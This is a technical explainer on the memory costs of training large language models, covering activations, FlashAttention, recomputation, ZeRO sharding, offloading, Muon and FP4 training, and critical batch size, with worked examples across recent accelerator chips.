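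| Part of the layer | What it stores | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, apart from the scores | its input, the queries, keys and values, its combined result, a dropout mask | 11 s b h |
| Attention scores | the scores before and after dropout, a dropout mask | 5 a s² b |
| Feed-forward block | its input, the widened list before and after the non-linear function, a dropout mask | 19 s b h |
| Two normalisation steps | their inputs | 4 s b h |

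Dropout is a training technique that sets random values to zero, and the mask records which ones. Apart from the attention scores, the feed-forward block takes the most memory because it expands each token's list of numbers to four times the normal length, and the layer stores two versions of the expanded list.

Unlike the other activations, the attention scores grow in number with the square of the sequence length, because each head compares every token with every other. GPT-3 had 96 heads, a width of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, which makes the second term in the brackets 80, more than twice the first. A single sequence passing through all 96 layers would leave 275 GB of activations.

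FlashAttention recalculates the scores during the backward pass instead of storing them. This removes the second term and cuts GPT-3's figure to 82 GB per sequence. Most training software now uses FlashAttention, so 34 s b h is the more useful starting point.

### What newer layers change

Many recent models have no dropout and use a different feed-forward block, called SwiGLU. It uses two separate matrices to make two wider lists from each token's list, then multiplies them entry by entry. In *Mixture-of-Channels*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 20.67 stored numbers, or about 41 bytes, per token for each unit of width in a Llama 2 layer with FlashAttention. The feed-forward block accounts for more than half of that total.

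Wu and colleagues count the final outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which Korthikanti and colleagues leave out. Without those two outputs, the figure is about 37 bytes, so the newer layer needs 10–20% more memory than the older formula gives. In measurements on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward block used 2.4 times as much memory as attention, close to the predicted ratio.

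Other changes to attention save little or no memory in training. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. This saves Llama 3 70B 3.5 bytes per token per unit of width, but its feed-forward block is wider than Llama 2's standard proportions would make it, which adds almost seven. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses the keys and values to save memory when the model writes text. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the compressed lists in training memory along with the full-size queries, keys and values, so the compression makes the activations larger.

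### The largest microbatch

Once the fixed part is in place, whatever memory remains is available for activations:

largest microbatch = (memory − fixed share) / activations per sequence, rounded down

For example, a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6.44 billion parameters might be trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The fixed part of its memory use is 103 GB, or 12.9 GB per chip if eight chips divide it equally. With FlashAttention, one sequence needs 34 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 32 bytes, or 36.5 GB.

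| Chip | HBM (GB) | Left for activations (GB) | Whole sequences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 67 | 1 | 15,100 |
| B200 | 180 | 167 | 4 | 37,500 |
| Ironwood | 206 (192 GiB) | 193 | 5 | 43,400 |
| TPU 8t | 216 | 203 | 5 | 45,600 |
| Rubin | 288 | 275 | 7 | 61,700 |

The last column gives the actual limit. Each token leaves about 4.5 MB of activations, however the tokens are divided into sequences, so an H100 could hold one sequence of 15,000 tokens or fifteen of 1,000. A single sequence of 32,768 tokens would need 146 GB, which is more than an H100 can hold.

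Without FlashAttention, none of these chips could hold even one sequence of 8,192 tokens, because storing the attention scores for 32 heads would raise the memory needed from 36.5 GB to 380 GB.

### What the estimate leaves out

These are upper limits, and the most important omission is the output layer. For every token, that layer produces a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, usually in FP32. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the logits for one 8,192-token sequence occupy 4.2 GB. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) also counts the probabilities the chip calculates from the logits, which would double the memory needed.

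Korthikanti and colleagues could reasonably ignore the output layer in 2022. By their formulas, it adds well under 1% to the activations of a 22-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 51,200 when the attention scores are stored. In the example here, it adds about 12% because the vocabulary is larger and the attention scores aren't stored.

This lowers the number of sequences that fit on three of the chips. Five sequences on an Ironwood leave about 11 GB free, but their logits need 21 GB, so only four would fit. Rubin drops from seven sequences to six. The TPU 8t drops from five to four, though it is less than 1 GB short of fitting the fifth. The B200 still fits four sequences, with about 4 GB to spare, and the H100 still fits one.

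The example also omits the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The table adds about 520 million parameters, or 1 GB per chip when eight chips share it. On an Nvidia GPU, the CUDA software takes another 1–2 GB.

Temporary buffers can be much larger. Chips exchange data faster in big blocks, so some programs copy all the gradients into one FP32 buffer before sending them. For the example model, that buffer would take 26 GB, though software can instead repeatedly fill a smaller buffer of fixed size.

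Some of the free memory may also be unusable. A chip allocates and frees blocks of different sizes throughout each step, which leaves gaps between the blocks that stay. If no gap is big enough for the next block, the program crashes even though the total free space is large enough. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw this happen with more than 30% of a GPU's memory free.

Pipelines need a different calculation because they have several microbatches in progress at once. Suppose eight stages share the example's 32 layers. The first stage has four layers, but in a common schedule it must keep the activations of eight microbatches until their gradients come back. These take as much memory as the activations of one microbatch across all 32 layers. Dividing a model into stages therefore reduces the fixed part on each chip but not the first stage's activations.

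### A small microbatch can still build a large batch

Memory limits the microbatch on each chip but not the global batch, because a chip can add up the gradients of many microbatches before each update. If eight H100s each process one sequence from the example at a time, a global batch of 4.2 million tokens takes 64 microbatches per chip. Each chip frees the activations after every microbatch and adds the new gradients to a single running total, so the 64th microbatch needs no more memory than the first.

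Developers depend on this because recent language models typically train with global batches of 4–60 million tokens, according to Hugging Face. Holding the example model's activations for 60 million tokens at once would take 267 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 3,000 H100s. How large the global batch should be depends on how models learn, not on memory capacity.

A small microbatch can still slow training down. The chip uses each weight it loads from HBM on fewer tokens, and it starts the same number of operations to do less work. If the weights are split among several chips, the chips also have to collect them again for every microbatch, whatever its size.

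In the example, collecting the weights for both passes and combining the gradients would take about 75 milliseconds over NVLink at full speed. An H100 at peak speed would need about 400 milliseconds to process one sequence of 8,192 tokens, so most or all of the exchange could happen during the computation. A microbatch of one 512-token sequence would take only 20 milliseconds, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data.

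When Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a 60-billion-parameter model on 64 to 400 GPUs, doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the total speed. Each GPU worked faster because it held a smaller share of the fixed part, which left room for a larger microbatch and so allowed more arithmetic for each exchange of gradients.

Most of the benefit, however, comes from the first few thousand tokens. A single 8,192-token sequence has 27 times the roughly 300 tokens needed to keep an H100's matrix units busy. Korthikanti and colleagues trained models of 175 billion, 530 billion and one trillion parameters on A100s with one 2,048-token sequence per microbatch. They reached an MFU of 51–56%, compared with 41.5% for a 22-billion-parameter model with four sequences per microbatch. This shows that one sequence can be enough, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the microbatch, because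 the bigger models also had bigger matrices, which help raise MFU.

For a dense model with long sequences, making room for a fifth sequence in the batch is unlikely to speed up training much. Extra memory helps more when it lets engineers avoid space-saving methods that slow training, such as recomputing activations.

### Memory has grown more slowly than speed

Over the long run, memory capacity and bandwidth have both grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) found that the peak speed of server hardware had increased 60,000-fold in 20 years, while memory bandwidth had increased only 100-fold. The memory on a single GPU had doubled about every two years, while the size of the largest Transformers had grown 410-fold every two years. Model growth has since slowed, and Llama 3 (2024) has only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 (2020).

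The table compares more recent chips. Its A100 and B200 figures agree with Patel and Singh (2026), who report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that speed rose roughly sevenfold and bandwidth roughly fourfold between the two chips. The TPU figures come from data in Jouppi and colleagues.

| From | To | Peak BF16 speed | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | TPU v4 | 6.0× | 2.0× | 1.7× |
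| TPU v4 | Ironwood | 8.4× | 6.0× | 6.1× |
| A100 (80 GB) | B200 | 7.2× | 2.3× | 3.9× |
| B200 | Rubin | 1.8× | 1.6× | 2.4× |

Memory capacity has grown more slowly than peak speed in every row of the table, and on Nvidia's chips it has fallen further behind than bandwidth has. On TPUs, the gap widened most between v2 and v4, when Google raised peak speed sixfold but only doubled HBM capacity. Google put much more memory on later TPUs.

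Rubin is an exception for bandwidth, which rose faster than BF16 speed. In FP8, however, Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B200, so both capacity and bandwidth have fallen further behind compute speed for anyone who trains in that format. Memory has also fallen further behind on the TPU 8t, which has only 5% more HBM than Ironwood and about 12% less bandwidth.

Chipmakers can add memory without waiting for a new processor. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 GB of HBM instead of 80 GB. The B300, an improved Blackwell chip, has 288 GB, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. That matches Rubin's capacity and is 60% more than the B200's.

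If computing speed grows faster than memory capacity, a chip processes the tokens it can hold in less time. The large multiplications still run at full speed, but the chip has less time to exchange weights and gradients while it computes. Keeping it busy would then require faster links or a larger microbatch.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, but the chips have to store all of them, along with their gradients and optimiser state. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, lists 685 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active for each token. At 16 bytes per parameter, the full model needs 11 terabytes. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would take about as much arithmetic per token but need only 0.6 terabytes.

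One might therefore expect the fixed part to take up most of the memory. Nvidia's engineers found the opposite when they estimated the requirements for training DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on 256 GPUs:

| What each GPU stores | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 |
| Master weights and optimiser state | 32.1 |
| Activations | 131.0 |
| Total | 199.5 |

This is more than an H100 or a B200 can hold, though it would fit on a B300. Spreading the experts over many GPUs divides the fixed part, but each GPU still has to store activations for its share of the text. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts, each of which stores its own intermediate results. Latent attention also expands its compressed lists into full-size ones, which take up another 30 GB.

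The amount of memory needed also varies from step to step. If many tokens in a microbatch are routed to the same expert, the GPU that holds it receives far more data than usual and may run out of memory, even if the average load would fit easily.

One long sequence also no longer guarantees enough work for the matrix units. If 4,096 tokens each go to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert receives 128 of them, less than half of what an H100 needs. Expert parallelism solves this by pooling tokens from many GPUs, but it adds all-to-all traffic between them. When 64 GPUs each process one such sequence and share a single set of experts, the average expert receives 8,192 tokens.

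Even so, with smaller matrices, more of the running time goes to other work. Nvidia's engineers measured matrix multiplications at about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing an answer needs no gradients, optimiser state or stored activations. It does need a key-value cache, which holds the keys and values of all the earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again for each new one. Patel and Singh give its size for one sequence in 16-bit format:

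cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, so an answer of 4,096 tokens needs 1.3 GB and one of 131,072 tokens needs 43 GB. Training activations take about 70 times as much memory per token as the cache, or 22 MB by the 34-byte rule.

Eight H100s have 640 GB of HBM between them. The model's weights take up 140 GB, which leaves room for the caches of about 370 answers of 4,096 tokens, or only 11 answers of 131,072 tokens.

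Memory capacity limits speed much more directly when generating answers than in training. Each answer is generated one token at a time, so an H100 has to work on about 300 answers together to keep its matrix units busy. With 11 answers, the large multiplications can reach at most 4% of the chip's peak. Attention stays limited by memory bandwidth regardless of the number of answers, because the chips have to read a separate cache for each one.

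Newer chips have improved more for this kind of work than in arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, which write long chains of text as they work through a task, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

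Developers who generate answers and train on the same chips also have to switch between two very different uses of memory. The training state for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1,120 GB, almost twice what those eight H100s can hold, so some systems move part of it to the host computers' memory while the model generates answers. Others use separate chips for the two jobs and send the new weights to the generating chips after an update. The answers used for training also vary widely in length, and padding them all to the length of the longest takes up memory that other answers could have used, so Nvidia's software packs short answers together instead.

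## Ways to train with less memory, and what they cost

One 8,192-token sequence leaves 36.5 GB of activations in the 6.4-billion-parameter example model, so an H100 that also stores an eighth of the training state has room for only one sequence. Engineers can fit more on the same chips, but this usually requires extra arithmetic or data transfer, or makes the model slightly worse. The methods range from FlashAttention, which also speeds up training, to full recomputation, which requires a third more arithmetic.

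### Recomputation

In full recomputation, the chip saves only each layer's input, which takes 2sbh bytes, and discards the layer's other activations during the forward pass. When the backward pass reaches that layer, the chip reruns the layer from its saved input, computes the gradients and frees the memory before moving on.

In the example model, the 32 saved inputs take up 2.1 GB per sequence, and the one layer the chip is working on needs another 1.1 GB. This brings the total per sequence down from 36.5 GB to 3.3 GB. An H100 can then hold 20 sequences instead of one, and an Ironwood with 192 GiB can hold 58 instead of five. A single sequence of 32,768 tokens takes 13 GB instead of 146 GB.

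At this point the output layer becomes the largest item. Its 4.2 GB of logits per sequence would cut the H100's limit from 20 sequences to about 10. Software can avoid most of this by computing the logits and the loss for a few thousand tokens at a time.

Recomputing activations adds roughly one extra forward pass, which raises the arithmetic by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. MFU excludes this extra work, so a chip that runs at 50% of its peak with the extra work included has an MFU of 37.5%.

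Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model on A100s:

| Method | Forward (ms) | Backward (ms) | Total (ms) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 7.7 | 11.9 | 19.6 | |
| Full recomputation | 7.7 | 19.5 | 27.2 | 39% |
| Selective recomputation | 7.7 | 13.2 | 20.9 | 7% |
| Selective recomputation with sequence parallelism | 7.2 | 13.1 | 20.3 | 4% |

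The backward pass overlapped some of its communication with arithmetic, so it took only about 1.5 times as long as the forward pass. The extra forward pass in full recomputation therefore added 39% to the running time rather than 33%.

Selective recomputation discards only the attention scores and the values calculated from them, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute. For GPT-3, this reduces activation memory by 70% and adds 2.7% to the arithmetic. For a 530-billion-parameter model, it reduces activation memory by 65% and adds 1.6% to the arithmetic.

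Sequence parallelism removes duplicate activations. When eight chips split each weight matrix between them, every chip still keeps its own copy of some activations, such as the inputs to the normalisation steps. These take up 10 of the 34 bytes per token per unit of width, and the other 24 are split, so each chip stores 10 + 24/8 = 13 bytes. With sequence parallelism, each chip handles an eighth of the tokens in those steps and stores 34/8 = 4.25 bytes. This adds almost no communication time, because the chips already add up their partial outputs in a two-stage exchange and can do the normalisation between the stages.

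Together, the two methods made whole training steps 29–32% faster than full recomputation, on models from 22 billion to one trillion parameters.

### FlashAttention

Most training software now uses FlashAttention, which never writes attention scores to HBM, so there are none to discard. Attention gives each token a score against every token it can refer to, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. Each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Older software stored the full table of scores because that sum seems to require every score at once.

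Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, instead worked through the table in blocks small enough for on-chip memory. Suppose one token has scores of 1, 2 and 3 against tokens whose values are 10, 20 and 30, and the chip can fit only two scores at a time:

1. The chip takes the scores 1 and 2. It subtracts the largest so far, 2, to keep the exponentials small, which gives 0.368 and 1. The running sum is 1.368, and the running weighted total is 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68.
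2. The next score, 3, is the new largest. The chip multiplies both running figures by 0.368 to put them on the new scale, then adds 1 to the sum and 30 to the weighted total. They become 1.503 and 38.71.
3. The chip divides 38.71 by 1.503 and gets 25.75, the same answer as with all three scores at once.

For the backward pass, the chip saves only the largest score and the sum for each token, and rebuilds each block of weights from the queries and keys when it needs them. In the example model, these numbers take about 2 MB per layer, compared with 10.7 GB for the scores and the values derived from them.

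FlashAttention also saves time. In a test on an A100 with a model the size of GPT-2 medium, it did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved 4.4 GB to and from HBM instead of 40.3 GB, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. It was faster despite the extra arithmetic because memory bandwidth had been the limit. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the sequence length.

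### Choosing what to recompute now

After discarding the scores, engineers look for other activations that take up a lot of memory and need little computation to rebuild. The output of the non-linear function in the feed-forward block is a good candidate. It accounts for 8 of the 34 bytes, and the chip can recalculate it from the function's stored input with a few operations per number. Discarding it cuts the example model's activations from 36.5 to 27.9 GB per sequence, so an H100 can hold two sequences instead of one.

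DeepSeek has made it easier to program which values to discard and recompute. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), developers mark individual tensors (arrays of numbers) to discard, and the software finds the smallest set of operations that will rebuild each one. For the connections between V4's layers, DeepSeek recomputes most of the values passed from layer to layer and the normalised inputs, but does not repeat heavy computation.

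Whether full recomputation is worthwhile depends on what else slows a run down. The Korean company SK Telecom made different choices for two models within a year. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a slowdown of "several tens of percent" from full recomputation in early experiments, so the engineers recomputed only the feed-forward layers and part of attention. For the next model, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes full recomputation in every layer, which freed enough memory for microbatches of four. Each GPU processed more text per second than with selective recomputation and a smaller microbatch, because the larger microbatch spread the fixed overhead of starting operations and filling the pipeline over more text.

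### Gradient accumulation

Accumulating gradients over several microbatches reproduces the update from a large batch because the loss for a batch is the average of the losses for its tokens, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If k microbatches have the same number of tokens, and g₁ to g_k are their average gradients, then the gradient for the whole batch is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k) / k

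This holds only if the weights stay the same until the last microbatch is finished. The optimiser also has to run after the gradients are averaged, because Adam squares them. If two microbatches give a weight gradients of 1 and 3, the batch gradient is 2 and its square is 4. Squaring each one first and then averaging would give 5.

The equivalence has a few exceptions:

- Microbatches may contain different numbers of tokens. If one has 1,000 tokens and an average loss of 2, and another has 3,000 tokens and an average loss of 3, the average over all the tokens is 2.75, not 2.5. Software has to divide by the total number of tokens.
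- Some calculations depend on the other examples in the batch. Batch normalisation, common in older image models, rescales each number using the average over the batch, so it gives different results on smaller pieces. Language models normalise each token separately and avoid this problem.
- Many mixture-of-experts models add a penalty when tokens are spread unevenly over the experts. Chips that calculate it for each microbatch demand an even spread within every small piece of text, which is stricter than demanding it over the whole batch.
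- Rounding errors differ, though keeping the running total in FP32 makes them very small.

Gradient accumulation takes more time but no extra arithmetic, because one chip processes in turn the microbatches that several chips could process at once. Hugging Face gives the example of a batch of 1,024 sequences on GPUs that can each hold two. With 128 GPUs, each one needs four microbatches per update, and with 512 it needs only one.

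### Sharding the training state

ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the weights, gradients and optimiser state among the chips instead of storing a full copy on each. It has three stages, each dividing more than the last. Stage 1 divides the optimiser state, including the master weights. Each chip updates its own share of the weights and sends the result to the others. Stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the weights themselves. PyTorch's version of stage 3 is called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP).

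With N chips and 16 bytes per parameter, the memory on each chip is:

| Method | Bytes per parameter | 6.4 billion parameters, 8 chips | 70 billion parameters, 64 chips | Traffic per update, one microbatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 16 | 103 GB | 1,120 GB | 1× |
| Stage 1 | 4 + 12/N | 35 GB | 293 GB | 1× |
| Stage 2 | 2 + 14/N | 24 GB | 155 GB | 1× |
| Stage 3 or FSDP | 16/N | 12.9 GB | 17.5 GB | 1.5× |

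The first two stages add no traffic because they only rearrange the usual exchange. After the first half of the exchange, each chip has the gradient totals for its share of the weights and updates that share. In the second half, the chips send one another the new weights instead of the gradient totals.

In stage 3, no chip has a complete layer, so the chips go through these steps:

1. Just before a layer's forward pass, they collect its weights from one another. They discard them afterwards.
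2. While one layer is running, they collect the weights for the next.
3. In the backward pass, they collect each layer's weights again, compute the gradients and add them up so that each chip keeps only its own share of the totals.
4. Each chip updates its share of the weights.

The chips therefore collect the weights twice and combine the gradients once, moving data equal to three times the model's size instead of two. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports traffic close to this pattern for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 16 of Huawei's Ascend processors, with 7.67 GB for collecting weights and 3.82 GB for combining gradients.

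The 1.5-fold increase applies when each update uses one microbatch. With 64 microbatches, plain data parallelism and stage 1 still send only twice the model's size per update, because the chips can wait until the end to exchange gradients. In stage 2, a chip has no room for the full running total of gradients, so the chips have to exchange them after every microbatch, and the traffic rises to 65 times the model's size. In stage 3, it rises to 192 times.

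Chips can often handle this traffic while they compute, but the overlap is not always complete. In the Ascend test, PyTorch's FSDP2 overlapped 71% of the communication with computation, leaving 917 milliseconds that did not overlap. A version arranged to suit the network cut this to 255 milliseconds without sending less data, partly because badly aligned data had been travelling at half speed.

Sharding doesn't reduce the memory needed for activations, because each chip processes different text, so it works best combined with recomputation. A 70-billion-parameter model with the dimensions of Llama 3 needs 183 GB for activations per 8,192-token sequence, so it won't fit on H100s even if the training state is split across 64 of them. Full recomputation cuts the activations to 13 GB per sequence, which leaves room for about four sequences on each GPU, not counting memory for the logits.

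### Moving data to the host computer

Each server's main processor, the CPU, also has ordinary memory, usually far more than the server's accelerators have in HBM. *ZeRO-Offload* keeps the master weights and optimiser state in CPU memory. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) explains that the GPU does the forward and backward passes while the CPU updates the weights. Besides activations, the GPU then stores 4 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

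Running the optimizer on the CPU is slower than running it on the GPU. A standard PCIe connection between an H100 and its host carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, while the GPU's HBM delivers 3,350 GB/s. For the 6.4-billion-parameter model on one H100, sending the gradients to the host takes 0.2 seconds, and bringing the new weights back takes another 0.2 seconds. The CPU also has to read and write about 180 GB to apply Adam, which takes 0.6 seconds if its memory runs at 300 GB/s. The same update would take about 0.05 seconds on the GPU.

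Offloading adds about one second per update. At peak speed the GPU needs 0.4 seconds to process one 8,192-token sequence, so with one sequence per update it would be idle most of the time. With 64 sequences per update, the delay makes each update only about 4% longer.

Data that the GPU needs for every microbatch is harder to move. The example's forward pass takes about 0.13 seconds at peak speed:

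| What the GPU moves | Size | Time over PCIe (64 GB/s) | Time over Grace Hopper's link (450 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved layer inputs | 2.1 GB | 0.03 s | 0.005 s |
| All the weights | 12.9 GB | 0.20 s | 0.03 s |
| All the activations | 36.5 GB | 0.57 s | 0.08 s |

Over PCIe, only the saved layer inputs can move in time, so offloading is a useful addition to full recomputation. Nvidia's Grace Hopper joins a CPU and a GPU with a much faster link, which has enough bandwidth for all three. *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) describes SuperOffload, software that uses this link to overlap the CPU's update with GPU work. Standard offloading leaves the GPU idle until the update is finished.

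### Lighter optimisers

Adam's two running averages take up 8 of the 16 bytes per parameter. Storing each value in eight bits can shrink them, with a separate scale for each block of values so that an extreme value in one block doesn't reduce precision in the others. According to *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025), this cuts the memory for the averages about fourfold while keeping training stable. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that saves roughly 420 GB of the 1,120 GB.

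Muon, an optimiser from 2024, keeps only one running average, which saves 4 bytes per parameter, or 280 GB for the same model. It updates each weight matrix as a whole. The matrix's gradient is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others, and Muon evens out these strengths before changing the weights. Embeddings and some other parameters still need Adam.

The main reason to use Muon is faster learning. *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer reached any given loss with 48–52% of the arithmetic that AdamW, the usual version of Adam, required. With equal arithmetic, Muon's final loss was 2–4% lower. If these gains hold for the largest models, they matter far more than the memory saved.

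Muon usually takes five rounds of multiplication to even out a matrix. For a square matrix 8,192 numbers wide, that adds about 1% to the arithmetic of a 4-million-token batch, if the chips divide the matrices among themselves instead of all repeating the same work. Muon also needs the complete gradient of each matrix, but ZeRO normally splits matrices wherever is convenient. DeepSeek solved this for V4 by assigning whole matrices to chips. This makes the chips' shares unequal, and padding them to the same size typically adds less than 10% to the memory they need.

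Attempts to compress Muon's remaining average have had mixed results. One variant, GUM, makes full-size updates to a random selection of layers and compressed updates to the rest. *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) points out that the random draw can select every layer, in which case GUM saves no memory compared with Muon.

### Training in eight and four bits

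Narrow number formats save memory mainly on activations, because the master weights and the optimiser's averages usually stay in FP32. The inputs that linear layers save for the backward pass take up 14 of the 34 bytes, so storing them in FP8 would cut the total by about 20%, and storing them in FP4 would cut it by about 30%.

Low-precision formats such as FP8 are mainly a way to train faster, and the gain can be modest. SK Telecom measured a speedup of only about 10% from FP8 for A.X K1. For A.X K2, it also sent weights between GPUs in FP8, which halves that traffic compared with BF16.

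FP4 makes training fragile in two ways. The numbers in a block share a scale, so one very large number leaves the others with less precision. If the largest number is 60 and the scale maps it to 6, a 2 in the same block becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Nvidia's method spreads the large value out by mixing the numbers in some of the matrices through addition and subtraction. Rounding can also push gradients repeatedly in the same direction. Stochastic rounding prevents this by rounding up or down at random so that the results average out to the original number. For example, 2.2 has an 80% chance of becoming 2 and a 20% chance of becoming 3.

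Several groups have measured how much worse the resulting models are. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) used a small model, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) used two medium-sized ones. Nvidia gives figures for larger models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Compared with | Loss higher by |
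|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.59% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | slightly over 1.5% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active | up to 25 trillion | BF16 | under 0.6% |
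| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | short BF16 runs | under 0.4% on average |

The Ultra result is the most impressive because of the model's size, but it is also the least direct, because Nvidia didn't train a second 550-billion-parameter model in BF16. Instead, it took copies after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. The gap between the FP4 and BF16 versions was still growing in the first two copies, from about 0.27% to 0.33%, so a model trained in BF16 from the start might be further ahead. In the third copy the gap shrank to 0.03%, but training had started to diverge in both versions by then. Since switching to BF16 didn't stop the divergence, FP4 probably didn't cause it.

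All these models kept some layers in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model into FP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They found that weaker methods often looked better at first, and that the ranking didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens. Short runs, including the small model's 60-billion-token run, are therefore weak evidence about long ones.

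Nvidia found little difference on most benchmarks despite the 1% gap in loss, but closing that gap could take much more arithmetic. In the Muon comparison, doubling the arithmetic lowered the loss by only 2–4%. At that rate, closing a 1% gap would take roughly 20–40% more arithmetic, and closing a 0.4% gap would take 7–15% more. These estimates are rough because they rely on results from other models. If FP4 speeds up a whole run as little as FP8 did for A.X K1, it may not save enough time to make up for the extra arithmetic. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, training the last part of the run in BF16 closes much of the gap and gives up little of the speed.

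### What large runs use

Recent large models combine several of these methods. DeepSeek-V4 uses ZeRO, selective recomputation and Muon. A.X K2 uses full recomputation, a sharded optimiser and FP8. ZeRO stage 3 is also widely used; *TorchTitan* (2024) describes FSDP2 as its PyTorch framework's default way to spread training over GPUs. In 2022 Korthikanti and colleagues considered sharding and offloading better suited to fine-tuning with few resources. This now looks too pessimistic about sharding, but it still fits offloading over PCIe.

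Muon has spread quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, among the models trained with it. FP4 has been less widely adopted outside Nvidia, which used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra and for the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

| Method | Memory saved | Cost | Use in large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | about 90% of activations in the example | a third more arithmetic | common |
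| Selective recomputation | depends on what the chip discards | a few per cent more time | standard |
| FlashAttention | all stored attention scores | none in speed; needs special kernels | standard |
| Sequence parallelism | two-thirds of activations with eight-way tensor parallelism | almost none | common with tensor parallelism |
| Gradient accumulation | activations of all but one microbatch | microbatches run one after another | standard |
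| ZeRO stage 1 | up to 12 of 16 bytes per parameter | no extra traffic | standard |
| ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP | nearly all 16 bytes per parameter | at least 1.5 times the traffic | common |
| Optimiser offloading | 12 of 16 bytes per parameter | about a second per update in the example | rare |
| 8-bit optimiser state | 6 of 16 bytes per parameter | some rounding error | mostly fine-tuning |
| Muon | 4 of 16 bytes per parameter | about 1% more arithmetic; harder to shard | growing |
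| FP8 | about a fifth of activations | some rounding error | common |
| FP4 | about 30% of activations | loss about 0.4–1.5% higher | mainly Nvidia |

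## How large a batch is useful, and how many chips one run can use

Gradient accumulation and sharding let engineers build a global batch of almost any size, however little memory each chip has. A larger global batch lets more chips work at the same time. But past a certain size, adding more text to the batch barely improves the update. The largest useful batch therefore helps determine how many chips can work on one model.

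### Gradient noise

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text. Suppose the true gradient of one weight is 0.1, but estimates from single sequences have a standard deviation of 2 around it. One sequence will often give the wrong sign. Averaging over B sequences divides the standard deviation by the square root of B. With 400 sequences it falls to 0.1, as large as the gradient itself. With 40,000 it falls to 0.01, and adding more sequences hardly changes the estimate.

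McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this idea into a theory. In its simplest form, their noise scale is the variance of the gradients from single examples, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In the one-weight example, that is 4 / 0.01 = 400 sequences. If the learning rate suits the batch size B, one update achieves

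progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / B)

Far below the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. Far above it, doubling the batch achieves almost nothing. Over a whole run, the amount of work needed to reach a given loss is then

steps = minimum steps × (1 + Bc / B)

data = minimum data × (1 + B / Bc)

Bc is the critical batch size, which should be close to the average noise scale during the run. A run approaches the minimum number of steps only with enormous batches, and the minimum amount of data only with tiny ones. If Bc is 16 million tokens, the formulas give:

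| Global batch (tokens) | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 5 | 1.25 |
| 16 million | 2 | 2 |
| 64 million | 1.25 | 5 |

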